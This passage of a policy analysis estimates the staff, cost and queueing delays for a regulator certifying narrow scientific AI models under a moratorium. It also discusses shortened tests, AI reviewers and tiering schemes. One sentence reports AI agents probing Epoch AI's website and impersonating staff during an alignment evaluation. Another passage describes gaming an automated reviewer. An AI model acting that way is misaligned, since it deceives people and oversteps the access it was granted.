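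The middle estimate is probably too high for all published models, because most of them are small and many have no dangerous use. Runs below the Monitored Threshold would not need inspectors either, and leaving them out would reduce the staff needed from 623 to 510. The true number is probably between 113 and 510.

The table covers only people who work directly on applications. Building test suites for six scientific fields and replacing them every two years would take about seven more people. If casework took up a fifth of all labour, as it does at the FDA, a regulator of monitored runs would employ about 150 people and spend $49 million a year, less than AISI's budget. A regulator of all published models would employ about 3,100 people and spend a little over $1 billion a year, one and a half times as much as the FDA's whole device programme.

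### Why queues grow near full capacity

The formula for open files is a form of Little's law:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of open files, *λ* is the arrival rate and *W* is the average time each file stays open. John Little published a proof in 1961, as he recounts in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). The law holds for any number of reviewers, any pattern of arrivals and any order of review. But the system has to be stable and stationary, according to *Little's Law* (2026), an online explanation. In practice, the regulator must be able to keep up with new files, and conditions must not be changing much.

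Applicants could use Little's law to check whether a regulator was meeting its official target for decision times. If the regulator had 40 open files and made 120 decisions a year, the average file would take about 17 weeks.

Little's law does not predict how long a file will take when the regulator is busy. The estimate of eight weeks assumes that a team is free to start work as soon as it has the documents. In the simplest model of a queue, there is one team, applications arrive at random and the time needed for each varies widely. If the team is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time (its utilisation), the average number of files with it, including those waiting, is *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*). Dividing by the arrival rate, as Little's law allows, gives:

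total time = service time ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

At 90% utilisation, the total time is ten times the service time, because a team cannot save up its idle hours. If nothing arrives for two weeks and then three applications come at once, a team with little slack will still be working through them when the next rush comes.

In the middle estimate, a team of three works on each file for three weeks, not counting the inspectors' work. The team also waits five weeks for people, documents, machines and laboratories, but it can work on other files in that time. One team can therefore handle at most 15 files in a 45-week year.

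| Utilisation | Applications a year | Weeks in the team's queue and under review | Total weeks | Files with the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| 80% | 12 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 30 | 35 | 9 |
| 95% | 14.25 | 60 | 65 | 19 |

Increasing applications from 12 to 13.5 a year adds 15 weeks to the average wait. The time spent queueing would be half as long if every review took exactly three weeks, but applications need anywhere from 2 to 40 person-weeks.

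Applications wait much less when several teams share a queue than when one team works alone. Eight teams could handle 120 applications a year only by being busy all the time, and their backlog would never stabilize. With nine teams, the standard formula for a shared queue gives an average wait of about two weeks before work starts, and with ten the wait is less than a week. Going from eight teams to ten would bring the casework staff to 35, including inspectors, and add $2 million a year, which is cheap for such a large reduction in delay.

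This only works if any team can review any application, but a virologist cannot judge a simulation of exploding stars. If each field had its own team, a field with 12 applications a year would wait 20 weeks for each decision, even when the biology teams had nothing to do. Training reviewers to cover two or three related fields would help.

A regulator could instead limit how many applications it accepts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which models a review body for AI output, shows that a fixed review capacity is not enough by itself to keep the backlog bounded. The body also has to limit admissions, for instance by raising the price of entry when the system is full, as a city does with a congestion charge. Under a moratorium, however, a developer that cannot get into the queue cannot train its model, so which science went ahead would depend on the price of entry. *Flow-by-Flow* also warns that a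 second queue can form wherever another step has its own limit. In the draft agreement, that step would be the visit by American and Chinese inspectors, and hiring more evaluators would not speed it up.

### The surge at the start

The first year would be harder than the table suggests. Little's law does not apply while a backlog is building up, but the time needed to clear one is easy to estimate:

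time to clear = backlog ÷ (yearly capacity − yearly arrivals)

The size of the backlog depends mainly on whether existing models need certificates. The draft agreement does not require them, because it restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues explain that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold by mid-2025, and that nobody can stop people from using those with openly released weights.

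That choice removes nearly all of the surge, leaving runs in progress on the first day, which would probably need approval to continue, and applications that arrive before the regulator is ready. At 120 approvals a year and four weeks per run, about nine runs would be in progress. The draft also gives states 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into monitored facilities. If the Technical Body decided nothing during that time, another 39 applications would accumulate, bringing the backlog to 48.

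Ten teams can decide 150 applications a year, 30 more than arrive, so they would need about 19 months to clear these 48. Twelve teams would need about ten months. A regulator with just enough spare capacity for a normal year would therefore keep its first applicants waiting, so it would make sense to borrow staff for the opening period.

The surge would be far larger if the regulator licensed use as well as training. Two years of releases across the sciences come to about 5,000 models. Each would take 9 person-weeks in the middle estimate, with no inspectors needed because there would be no training run to visit. The total would be 1,000 person-years and cost $333 million. A regulator with the 623 staff in the table and a fifth more in reserve would need eight years to finish. Restricting the requirement to existing models above the Monitored Threshold would leave about 160 models and 32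 person-years, which is manageable.

If existing models were allowed to continue, nobody would check whether they were narrow. Developers would also have a reason to finish large training runs before the agreement took effect. That would reduce the number of early applications but increase the number of models that no regulator had examined.

### Updates and derivatives

The regulator would also have to review existing models again if their developers retrained them with more than 10^22 FLOP, although the draft's ceiling on post-training would rule out the largest updates.

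Updates could eventually outnumber new models. The 120 approvals a year in the middle scenario include 80 new models and only 40 other runs. If developers instead retrained each new model once a year for three years, using more than 10^22 FLOP each time, then after three years the regulator would receive 80 new models and 240 updates a year. Retraining just 20 weather models every month at that scale would also require 240 approvals a year.

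The labour this takes depends on how much review each update needs. FDA fees give a rough idea of how much less work a change might involve than a full application. According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, a full application for a high-risk device costs $636,732 in the 2027 fiscal year. A significant change to an approved device costs $95,510, or 15% of that, and a notice of a change in manufacturing costs $10,188, or less than 2%.

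| Rule for the 240 updates | Person-weeks a year, including new models | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each needs a full certificate | 3,520 | 78 |
| Each needs a short review and both inspectors | 1,684 | 37 |
| The regulator approves a plan for updates in advance | 960 | 21 |

The short review is assumed to take 15% of the usual labour, plus two person-weeks for the inspectors. Advance approval is assumed to add one person-week per new model to examine the plan, after which updates that follow the plan need no new application.

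Advance approval would require 57 fewer staff than full certificates, but the draft allows it only for small changes within a single run. Negotiators would have to add a rule for repeated runs.

Such a rule would suit a weather model whose developers update it with another month of readings from the same instruments. Protein models are riskier. In October 2026, AISI reported that leaving dangerous data out of the training of open protein models is effective, but that fine-tuning may undo the effect. An advance plan for a protein model would therefore have to name the permitted data sources, and any new source would require a new review of the certificate.

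Derivatives add the most applications if every published model needs a certificate, because few fine-tuning runs would reach a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's biology database are derivatives. If that share holds in the other natural sciences, letting derivatives inherit their parent models' certificates would remove about 490 applications a year and reduce the staff needed by about 120.

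Inheritance also links the certificates. If evaluators found a dangerous ability in ESM-2, the protein model with 58 derivatives in the database, all 58 might need a new review at once. Those reviews would take nearly 12 person-years, and the models' users would have to wait for the results.

### Who would pay

Under the draft, applicants would pay no fee. The United States and China could easily share the $49 million a year for monitored runs. If every published model needed a certificate, the bill could reach $1 billion, and the governments would be more likely to ask developers to contribute.

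Taxpayers and company fees both fund the FDA. In the 2025 fiscal year, about two thirds of its fee income came from annual registration of factories and other establishments, not from applications. This keeps application fees well below the cost of a review. The current fee for a device similar to an existing one is $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business, while the full cost of a review is around $100,000.

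Without such a subsidy, a flat fee would add proportionally far more to the cost of small training runs than large ones. The fee would have to be about $82,000 per certificate to recover the direct cost in the middle estimate. The table compares this fee with the price of the training compute at $2.50 per H100-hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Price of training compute | Full fee of $82,000 | Quarter fee of $20,500 |
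|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $70 | 1,170 times | 290 times |
| 10^22 | $7,000 | 12 times | 3 times |
| 10^23 | $70,000 | 1.2 times | 29% |
| 10^24 | $700,000 | 12% | 3% |

A drug company that trained a model just below the Strict Threshold might treat the full fee as a minor expense. For a university group just above the Monitored Threshold, the fee would be twelve times the cost of compute, and still three times that cost with the FDA's discount for small businesses. A fee proportional to training compute would be fairer, and so would an annual charge on the owners of large chip clusters.

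Besides paying fees, applicants have to prepare documents, answer questions and show inspectors around. A company that applies ten times a year can employ a specialist for this, but a university group that applies once every few years has to learn the procedure each time. Delay also hurts a group more if its only researcher on the project has a one-year contract.

Smaller developers also fear that official review will favour large companies. In August 2026 the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine a closed frontier model for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports concern among smaller and open-source laboratories that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. Certificates of narrowness could have a similar effect if hospitals or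 journals began to expect them even for models that did not legally need them.

### Would certification stop academic research?

Universities build most published biological models, and few have money to spare for certification. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic hardware, surveyed university AI researchers about their compute. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one run of a test for general assistants can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget.

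This objection would be very strong if every published model needed a certificate. Training DNABERT, the small DNA model, would cost about $75 in compute today. Its developers would hardly have waited eight weeks for permission or paid $82,000 for it. Many groups would probably stop training models and use those that already had certificates. Others might keep training without telling the regulator, which would have little chance of noticing a run that fits on a few consumer graphics cards.

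A compute threshold avoids most of this testing, because only about 80 of an estimated 2,300 new models a year in the natural sciences, or 3.5%, exceed 10^22 FLOP. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, expects thousands of researchers to need only four to eight H100s, mostly to fine-tune or run existing models, and few to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks.

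Some academic work would still exceed the threshold. Epoch AI lists ProtBERT, ProtT5-XXL and the Nucleotide Transformer among the biological models that academic and industry laboratories have trained with at least 10^22 FLOP. Such projects are likely to come from well-equipped universities. The paper *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national research systems between 2014 and 2023. These universities often have offices that deal with regulators, so they could handle a few applications a year more easily than a small college could.

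The margin is thinner than it looks from the 3.5%. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, four H100s would reach the threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 29 days, and eight would reach it in 15. The typical academic has older chips and uses them for days, not weeks, so stays below the threshold for now. But if the Technical Body cut the threshold to a third each year to keep pace with better algorithms, four H100s would cross it in ten days after one year and in three days after two, and an ordinary academic experiment could then need American and Chinese signatures.

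The threshold would not exempt universities from the rest of the agreement either. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility, even if each run on it is small. A university might have to move its chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because many people already rent computers that way. However, most academics in the 2024 survey relied on machines at their own institutions.

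### The assumption that matters most

The next table starts from the middle case of 29 staff and changes one assumption at a time. Only the comparison for updates starts from a higher workload, because it adds 240 updates a year.

| Assumption | Range | Staff on casework | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models need a certificate | 3 to 2,550 a year | 0.7 to 623 | 850 |
| Labour per certificate | 2 to 40 person-weeks | 5 to 107 | 20 |
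| Number of monitored runs | 45 to 300 a year | 11 to 73 | 7 |
| Rule for updates | Advance plan to full certificate | 21 to 78 | 4 |

The threshold matters far more than any other input. Labour per certificate is second, and it is the least certain input because nobody has certified a model as narrow. Compute makes little difference. Replacing the lowest compute estimate with the highest would raise the annual cost of certifying monitored runs from $9.8 million to $12.2 million.

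Other proposals would set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, finds that only four specify compute thresholds. Licensing or monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but at 10^25 in the proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre. The largest scientific model counted here, Evo 2, used less than a quarter of 10^25 FLOP, so under those two proposals a regulator might not receive any applications from science in its first year.

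With the lower threshold, a regulator of monitored runs could keep up at first if it found about 35 qualified people for casework. But lowering the Monitored Threshold to 10^21 FLOP after two years would bring in about 480 models a year. With the same allowance for repeated runs, that would mean 720 approvals and 176 casework staff. Hiring about 140 more specialists in two years would be difficult, given that the FDA's device programme, which has about 2,000 people, hired 79 in 2025.

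Even if the threshold stayed fixed, the workload would grow, because developers keep training larger models. Epoch AI projects that the number of AI models of all kinds above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warns that such growth could make a fixed threshold hard to operate. Scientific models are much smaller, but the number above 10^22 FLOP would also grow if their developers kept scaling up. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but the regulator would then examine fewer of the biological models that are dangerous despite their small size.

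## Can automation and shared testing make certification cheap enough?

A regulator that cannot hire fast enough could try to reduce the work each certificate requires. Researchers have found ways to shorten tests of language models, and AI systems can do some of a reviewer's reading. Regulators could also share results instead of each testing the same model.

### Shorter tests

Many items in a test suite reveal little about how models differ, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts a number on this. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the information that the task gives about the model's ability is:

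*p*(1 − *p*)

The information a task gives peaks at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of solving it. A task the model solves one time in a hundred gives only 4% as much, so an evaluator who wants to rank models can drop it and lose little information.

Fixed language tests can be made much smaller. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to reduce a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. The Flash-HELM procedure first gives every model a test that takes little compute, then runs the detailed test only on the top candidates.

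Agent tests have fewer tasks to drop, and each task takes many steps. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, reducing the work of testing by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5. On an eighth, the programming test SciCode, only about four of the 65 tasks fell in that range, too few for a usable test.

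Evaluators can also stop a run before it ends. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on past runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. In one of their examples, an agent repaired a program at step 23 of 45 and spent the rest of the run on further checks. Stopping as soon as either classifier was confident saved 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks, and the predicted outcome was right 89% to 97% of the time.

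No general method shortens tests that involve training, such as The Well, so evaluators can spend less on them only by measuring less. OpenAI did something similar with PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can replicate research papers. A cheaper version of the test costs about $4,200 a run instead of $9,500, but it doesn't execute the agent's code.

The table applies these savings to the tests for a scientific assistant built on a large language model.

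| Test | Full version (H100-hours) | Saving | Short version (H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad language tests (HELM) | 4,200 | 100 times | 42 |
| AISI's cyber tasks | 1,400 | 2 to 3.5 times | 400 to 700 |
| RE-Bench, five passes | 1,700 | None | 1,700 |
| **Total** | **7,300** | | **2,100 to 2,400** |

The short version would save about $12,000, which is small compared with the roughly $300,000 of labour in the high estimate. For a protein model in the middle estimate, most of the $500 compute cost is for further training, so the short version would save little.

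### Rankings and absolute judgements

These methods work well for deciding which of two models is better. But a certificate depends on whether a particular model has an ability it should not have, and short tests are much worse for determining that.

Ndzomga found that the best short tests ranked agents almost as the full tests did, even under changed conditions such as unfamiliar software around the agents, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 (1 would be an identical order). The short tests were less reliable for predicting the agents' actual scores. The share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90% to 54% when the evaluator had to predict a random fifth of the agents from the rest. Ndzomga advises against using short tests to make absolute claims about capability.

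Rare abilities are the hardest to catch with a shortened test suite. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, of which ten test for a dangerous ability that few models have. A random sample of five tasks, a hundredfold reduction, would miss all ten about 90% of the time, while a random half of the suite would almost never miss them all. But a filter that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty would drop all ten, however many other tasks it kept, because nearly every earlier model would have failed them. Ndzomga found that dropping the hardest tasks is the main reason this filter ranks agents so well.

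Early stopping has a similar weakness. If the classifier wrongly predicts failure, the evaluator ends a run that would have succeeded and records the ability as absent. A certifier could turn off the failure classifier and stop early only on predicted success, but it would save less.

Ndzomga defends rankings by arguing that full tests do not measure absolute ability well either, since some graders accept wrong answers and the tasks are rarely a fair sample of what matters. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but the regulator still has to decide whether to clear a model. It could base the decision partly on whether the model is weaker than one it has already cleared. This would help with general ability, but it could still let through a model that is weaker on average and better at designing toxins.

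Running cheap tests first is more promising, because one clear success outside the declared field can be enough to refuse a certificate. Models that fail the cheap tests still need the expensive ones, however, since they may pass a harder test after elicitation. If one applicant in ten were plainly too general, cheap tests would spare the regulator at most a tenth of the expensive ones.

The regulator would also need results from earlier models to decide which tasks to keep. Ndzomga puts the minimum at five to ten full runs, with closer to 15 needed for stable results. A field with three monitored models a year would take five years to supply 15 runs, unless the regulator also tested smaller models.

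### Do falling prices help a tester?

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives an example from a test of PhD-level science. A score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

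Estimates by other methods vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that these prices roughly halved each year, but that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens.

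Testing the newest models is becoming more expensive. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) explains that reasoning models do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. Finding out what the latest ones can do might therefore cost millions of dollars a year. The same abilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use, so a government that skips the expensive tests gets little warning before they spread.

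A moratorium would change both trends. The cost of testing the most capable general model would stop climbing because no new frontier models would appear, and prices would probably fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance drops 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and without new frontier models, every level would eventually be old. Developers have also cut prices by training new models, such as Luna, and the draft agreement would restrict both that training and research on better algorithms.

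A tester gains less from falling prices than an ordinary customer. A customer who wants a score of 75% can switch to a cheaper model, but a tester has to run the model the applicant submitted. Running it becomes cheaper only as chips and the software that serves the model improve. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fall six times as fast as computing prices, which implies that computing gets about a third cheaper each year. At that rate, the $500 of compute in the middle estimate would cost about $330 after one year.

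Developers in the exempt sciences could still scale up their models, however, at least to the Strict Threshold, and larger models take more compute to test. The compute used to train the largest protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing falls. Cottier's rising costs are therefore the better guide for the largest scientific models, while small models of a fixed size should slowly become cheaper to test. Even if the middle estimate rose tenfold, it would be only $5,000, less than the cost of one person-week of labour.

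### AI systems as reviewers

Falling prices matter more if AI does the reviewing, because a regulator can choose the cheapest model that is good enough. A person-week costs about $7,400 at the FDA's rate. According to Shi and colleagues, a frontier model could attempt 517 software tasks for $2,270 in June 2026.

The closest test of AI reviewers against human experts is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026). A language model wrote 120 extracts from technical documents about fictional AI systems, for uses such as credit scoring and exam supervision. Some of the systems broke a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, rated the extracts' compliance from 1 to 5, with three people reading each extract. Ten language models then rated the same extracts.

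| Reviewer | Agreement with the median expert (1 is perfect) | Average difference from the expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | Not given here |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.07 lower |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.46 higher |
| o3 mini | 0.62 | 0.74 higher |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on all but seven extracts. These models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. But o3 mini was more generous than the experts on 54% of the extracts and stricter on fewer than 2%. In certification, a generous reviewer would wrongly clear models. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less generous but also agreed less with the experts.

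The experts were an imperfect standard because they agreed only moderately, and one extract received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The models also had an easier job than a certifier would, since they judged short extracts against one article of a written law. An application for a narrow exemption would include training data and code, with no fixed list of requirements to check them against.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI systems that run elicitation. Much of this work consists of trying training settings and comparing results, which suits an agent because it can run without breaks. If the agent gets a protein model to do something outside its declared purpose, an expert can repeat the test to check the result. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the agent may have searched badly. The regulator would therefore have to test the agent first on models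 whose hidden abilities are already known.

Automating the writing of new tests looks further off, because METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. General office work is not fully automated either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. Agents also need supervision. In October, during another company's alignment evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff.

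### Blind spots and tailored applications

If the same AI model reads the application, writes the tests and interprets the results, one weakness can affect all three steps. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of serious faults will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they use the same model and make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies may help, but models trained on similar text can miss the same faults.

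*AIReg-Bench* leaves it unclear how serious this is. An OpenAI model wrote the extracts, and the two most generous reviewers, o3 mini and GPT-4o, were also OpenAI models. But GPT-5 and o3, also from OpenAI, were slightly stricter than the experts.

Applicants could exploit a predictable automated reviewer. A developer who knew or guessed which reviewing model the regulator used could run a draft application through it, rewrite the weak passages and repeat until the score was high. This would cost very little and would not make the model being certified any narrower. Marino and colleagues did not test for this, since nobody revised their extracts to raise the scores.

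The regulator could keep its instructions to the AI reviewer secret and change the model it uses from time to time. It would be safer still to give little weight to the applicant's prose and have the AI examine things that are harder to misrepresent, such as the data files, the code and the finished weights. A person should then decide whether to issue the certificate.

### Reusing results

Testers often pay for tests that somebody else has already run. The EvalEval Coalition is trying to reduce this duplication with a shared format for results, described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Each record lists who ran the test, the model, how they accessed it, the settings and what the score means. It can also include the model's individual answers. By May 2026 the public database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner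 and colleagues estimate that running those tests again would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Many of the records lack information that a regulator would need. On average across the 31 source formats, only 27% of records name the platform that ran the model, and 3% give its number of parameters. Such details can change a result substantially. One version of Meta's LLaMA scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge test in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different software.

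Old results can also contain errors that look like missing abilities. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the individual scores with the official ones. In one reasoning test, the official record for the model Pythia contained blank answers that had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers with low but positive scores. A regulator that reused the official score could have certified that an ability was absent when the software had returned no answers.

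The EvalEval Coalition's format works best for text models. To reuse a test of a protein model, another regulator would also need to know which data the evaluators used for fine-tuning, which training settings they tried and how many candidate designs they drew. The coalition lets contributors propose new fields, so regulators could propose these.

Under the draft agreement, one Technical Body decides for the whole coalition, so sharing tests would save little work unless the United States and China each insisted on their own. It would save much more if many national regulators certified the same models. Five regulators working separately would need 45 person-weeks for a typical model, excluding inspectors. If one did the full review and the other four only read the application and wrote their own decisions, the total would fall to 15 person-weeks. The regulators could also share test suites,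 each of which takes an estimated 100 person-weeks to build.

Sharing tests carries risks. If five regulators rely on one faulty test, they will all make the same mistake. Developers could also train on published questions, and some questions about biology are dangerous to publish. The shared format keeps overall scores in a separate file from individual prompts and answers, so regulators could publish the scores and exchange the rest privately. A second regulator could rerun a few items to check that the first had tested properly.

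### What each measure saves

| Measure | Compute | Expert labour | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests | Large savings for language tests, almost none where testing requires training | Little change | Less machine time |
| Cheaper computing | About a third less each year for a test of fixed size | No change | No change |
| AI reviewers | Slightly more | Perhaps half, excluding inspectors | About 1.5 weeks less |
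| Shared results | One full test instead of several | No repeated testing, but each regulator still decides | Shorter for every regulator after the first |

My guess is that AI reviewers could halve the 9 person-weeks of non-inspection work in the middle estimate. A certificate would then take 6.5 person-weeks of work instead of 11, and would be finished in 6.5 weeks instead of 8. The casework staff for 120 monitored runs a year would fall from 29 to 17. The American and Chinese inspectors would still need two person-weeks per run, and the three weeks of waiting for people and documents would remain.

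Even without inspectors, certifying every published model would take about 255 casework staff, down from 510. If casework again made up a fifth of all labour, the regulator would employ nearly 1,300 people and spend about $425 million a year.

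## What would be lost by sorting models into tiers?

Under tiered certification, some models that ought to be refused would be cleared without being tested. The regulator would sort models by features that are quick to check, fully test the ones that look risky and clear the rest after a short review. With this approach, a regulator of all published models could need well under 255 casework staff.

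### Sorting rules

Training compute is the easiest feature to sort by, because developers have to plan it before a run starts and inspectors can compare the plan with the chips and power the facility uses. Output type is almost as easy, since it is part of the design.

Training data take longer to check but give better evidence of what a model could have learned. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how the US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, lowered its reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations if the training data were "primarily" biological sequences. If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could add other data until sequences made up 49% of the total, and the threshold would rise a thousandfold.

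A regulator could also sort models by how hazardous their field is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, would put systems for biological design, critical infrastructure, defence and several other fields in a higher tier than equally capable general-purpose systems. Hazard also varies within a field. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, focuses on tools that help people design organisms or plan experiments, and mostly leaves aside tools for benign classification or quality control.

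Finally, a regulator could sort by descent and let a derivative of a certified model inherit all or part of its certificate.

The table applies the other four rules to two real kinds of model and two invented examples. "Yes" means the model would need full testing under that rule.

| Model | Compute above 10^22 FLOP | Generates language | Trained on general text or human viruses | Hazardous field |
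|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small predictor of viral mutations, 10^20 FLOP (invented) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry assistant fine-tuned from a language model (invented) | No, if only new compute counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a regulator used only the compute rule, it would test the weather model and exempt the virus model. The hazard rule gives a sensible answer in all four cases, but it would flag nearly all of the 1,174 biology models in Epoch AI's database, so it would save little work unless the regulator divided biology into narrower categories. A workable system would have to combine several rules.

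### Aguirre's risk tiers

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, Aguirre (2025) proposes tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best.

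| Tier | Models | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus safeguards such as a kill switch |
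| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, counts as strong in intelligence but weak in generality, and it does not act by itself. It would presumably be in tier RT-1, so its developers could train it without asking for permission.

GPT-4 would be in the same tier, because Aguirre counts it as strong only in generality. That placement makes sense for a scheme that targets dangerous combinations, but it would not work for a narrow exemption, because GPT-4 is a general model. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists it among models with estimated training compute above 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the draft agreement's Strict Threshold.

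The tiers can also place a dangerous specialist model too low. In a footnote, Aguirre writes that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but gives no general rule for identifying such cases.

Applying the tiers before training would be difficult as well. Evo 2's developers trained it to predict the next letter of DNA, and it turned out to be useful for predicting the effects of genetic variants. On a strict reading of the definition, that is a sign of generality. If Evo 2 also matched human experts, it would belong in RT-2. But RT-2 requires registration before training, when nobody could know what the model would be able to do.

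Aguirre would also make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its model is narrow, meaning that it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the argument. That approval would be close to a certificate of narrowness, and the review would take much the same expert labour.

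### The European Commission's test

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, so officials had to decide which models count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute and output type, because the Commission considered a list of required abilities infeasible. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

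The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is still outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and the rules cover an unusually versatile model even if it falls below the compute threshold. The guidelines give several examples of models that took 10^24 FLOP to train but are out of scope.

| Purpose of the model | Meets the criterion? | Why it is out of scope |
|---|---|---|
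| Modelling weather or physical systems | No, it produces no language, images or video from text | Can do only a narrow set of tasks |
| Playing chess or video games | No, for the same reason | Can do only a narrow set of tasks |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, it produces text | Can do only a narrow set of tasks |

The only scientific example is weather and physical systems. Each exclusion depends on the model actually being limited to its task, so someone may still have to check. But for a weather model, two easily verified facts settle most of that question, and a regulator under a moratorium could adopt the same approach with little risk.

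None of the examples comes from biology. Evo 2 is well above the compute threshold, but it produces DNA sequences, which are not language in the ordinary sense, so it would probably be outside the rules too. That exclusion is reasonable in a law about general-purpose models, but a narrow exemption would need a separate rule for hazard.

Mistakes also matter less under the AI Act than they would under a moratorium. If the European Commission wrongly leaves a model out, the model's developer avoids duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. A regulator that made the same mistake under a moratorium would allow a training run that the moratorium was meant to stop.

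The Commission also wrote the guidelines with companies in mind, but most applicants for a narrow exemption would be universities. After a public consultation, it raised the compute threshold because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academics and non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of what the law should cover.

One part of the EU's procedure would transfer well. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees must supply the evidence. The extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A similar rule would fill the draft agreement's gap on withdrawing certificates.

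### RAND's index of biological tools

The closest thing to a working system of tiers for scientific models is the Global Risk Index, by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and viral vector design, and found 1,131 tools in 76 countries. (The analysis that found 1,107 tools, also in 76 countries, was probably an earlier version of this count.) The researchers then narrowed the list to 57 state-of-the-art tools and gave each a composite score.

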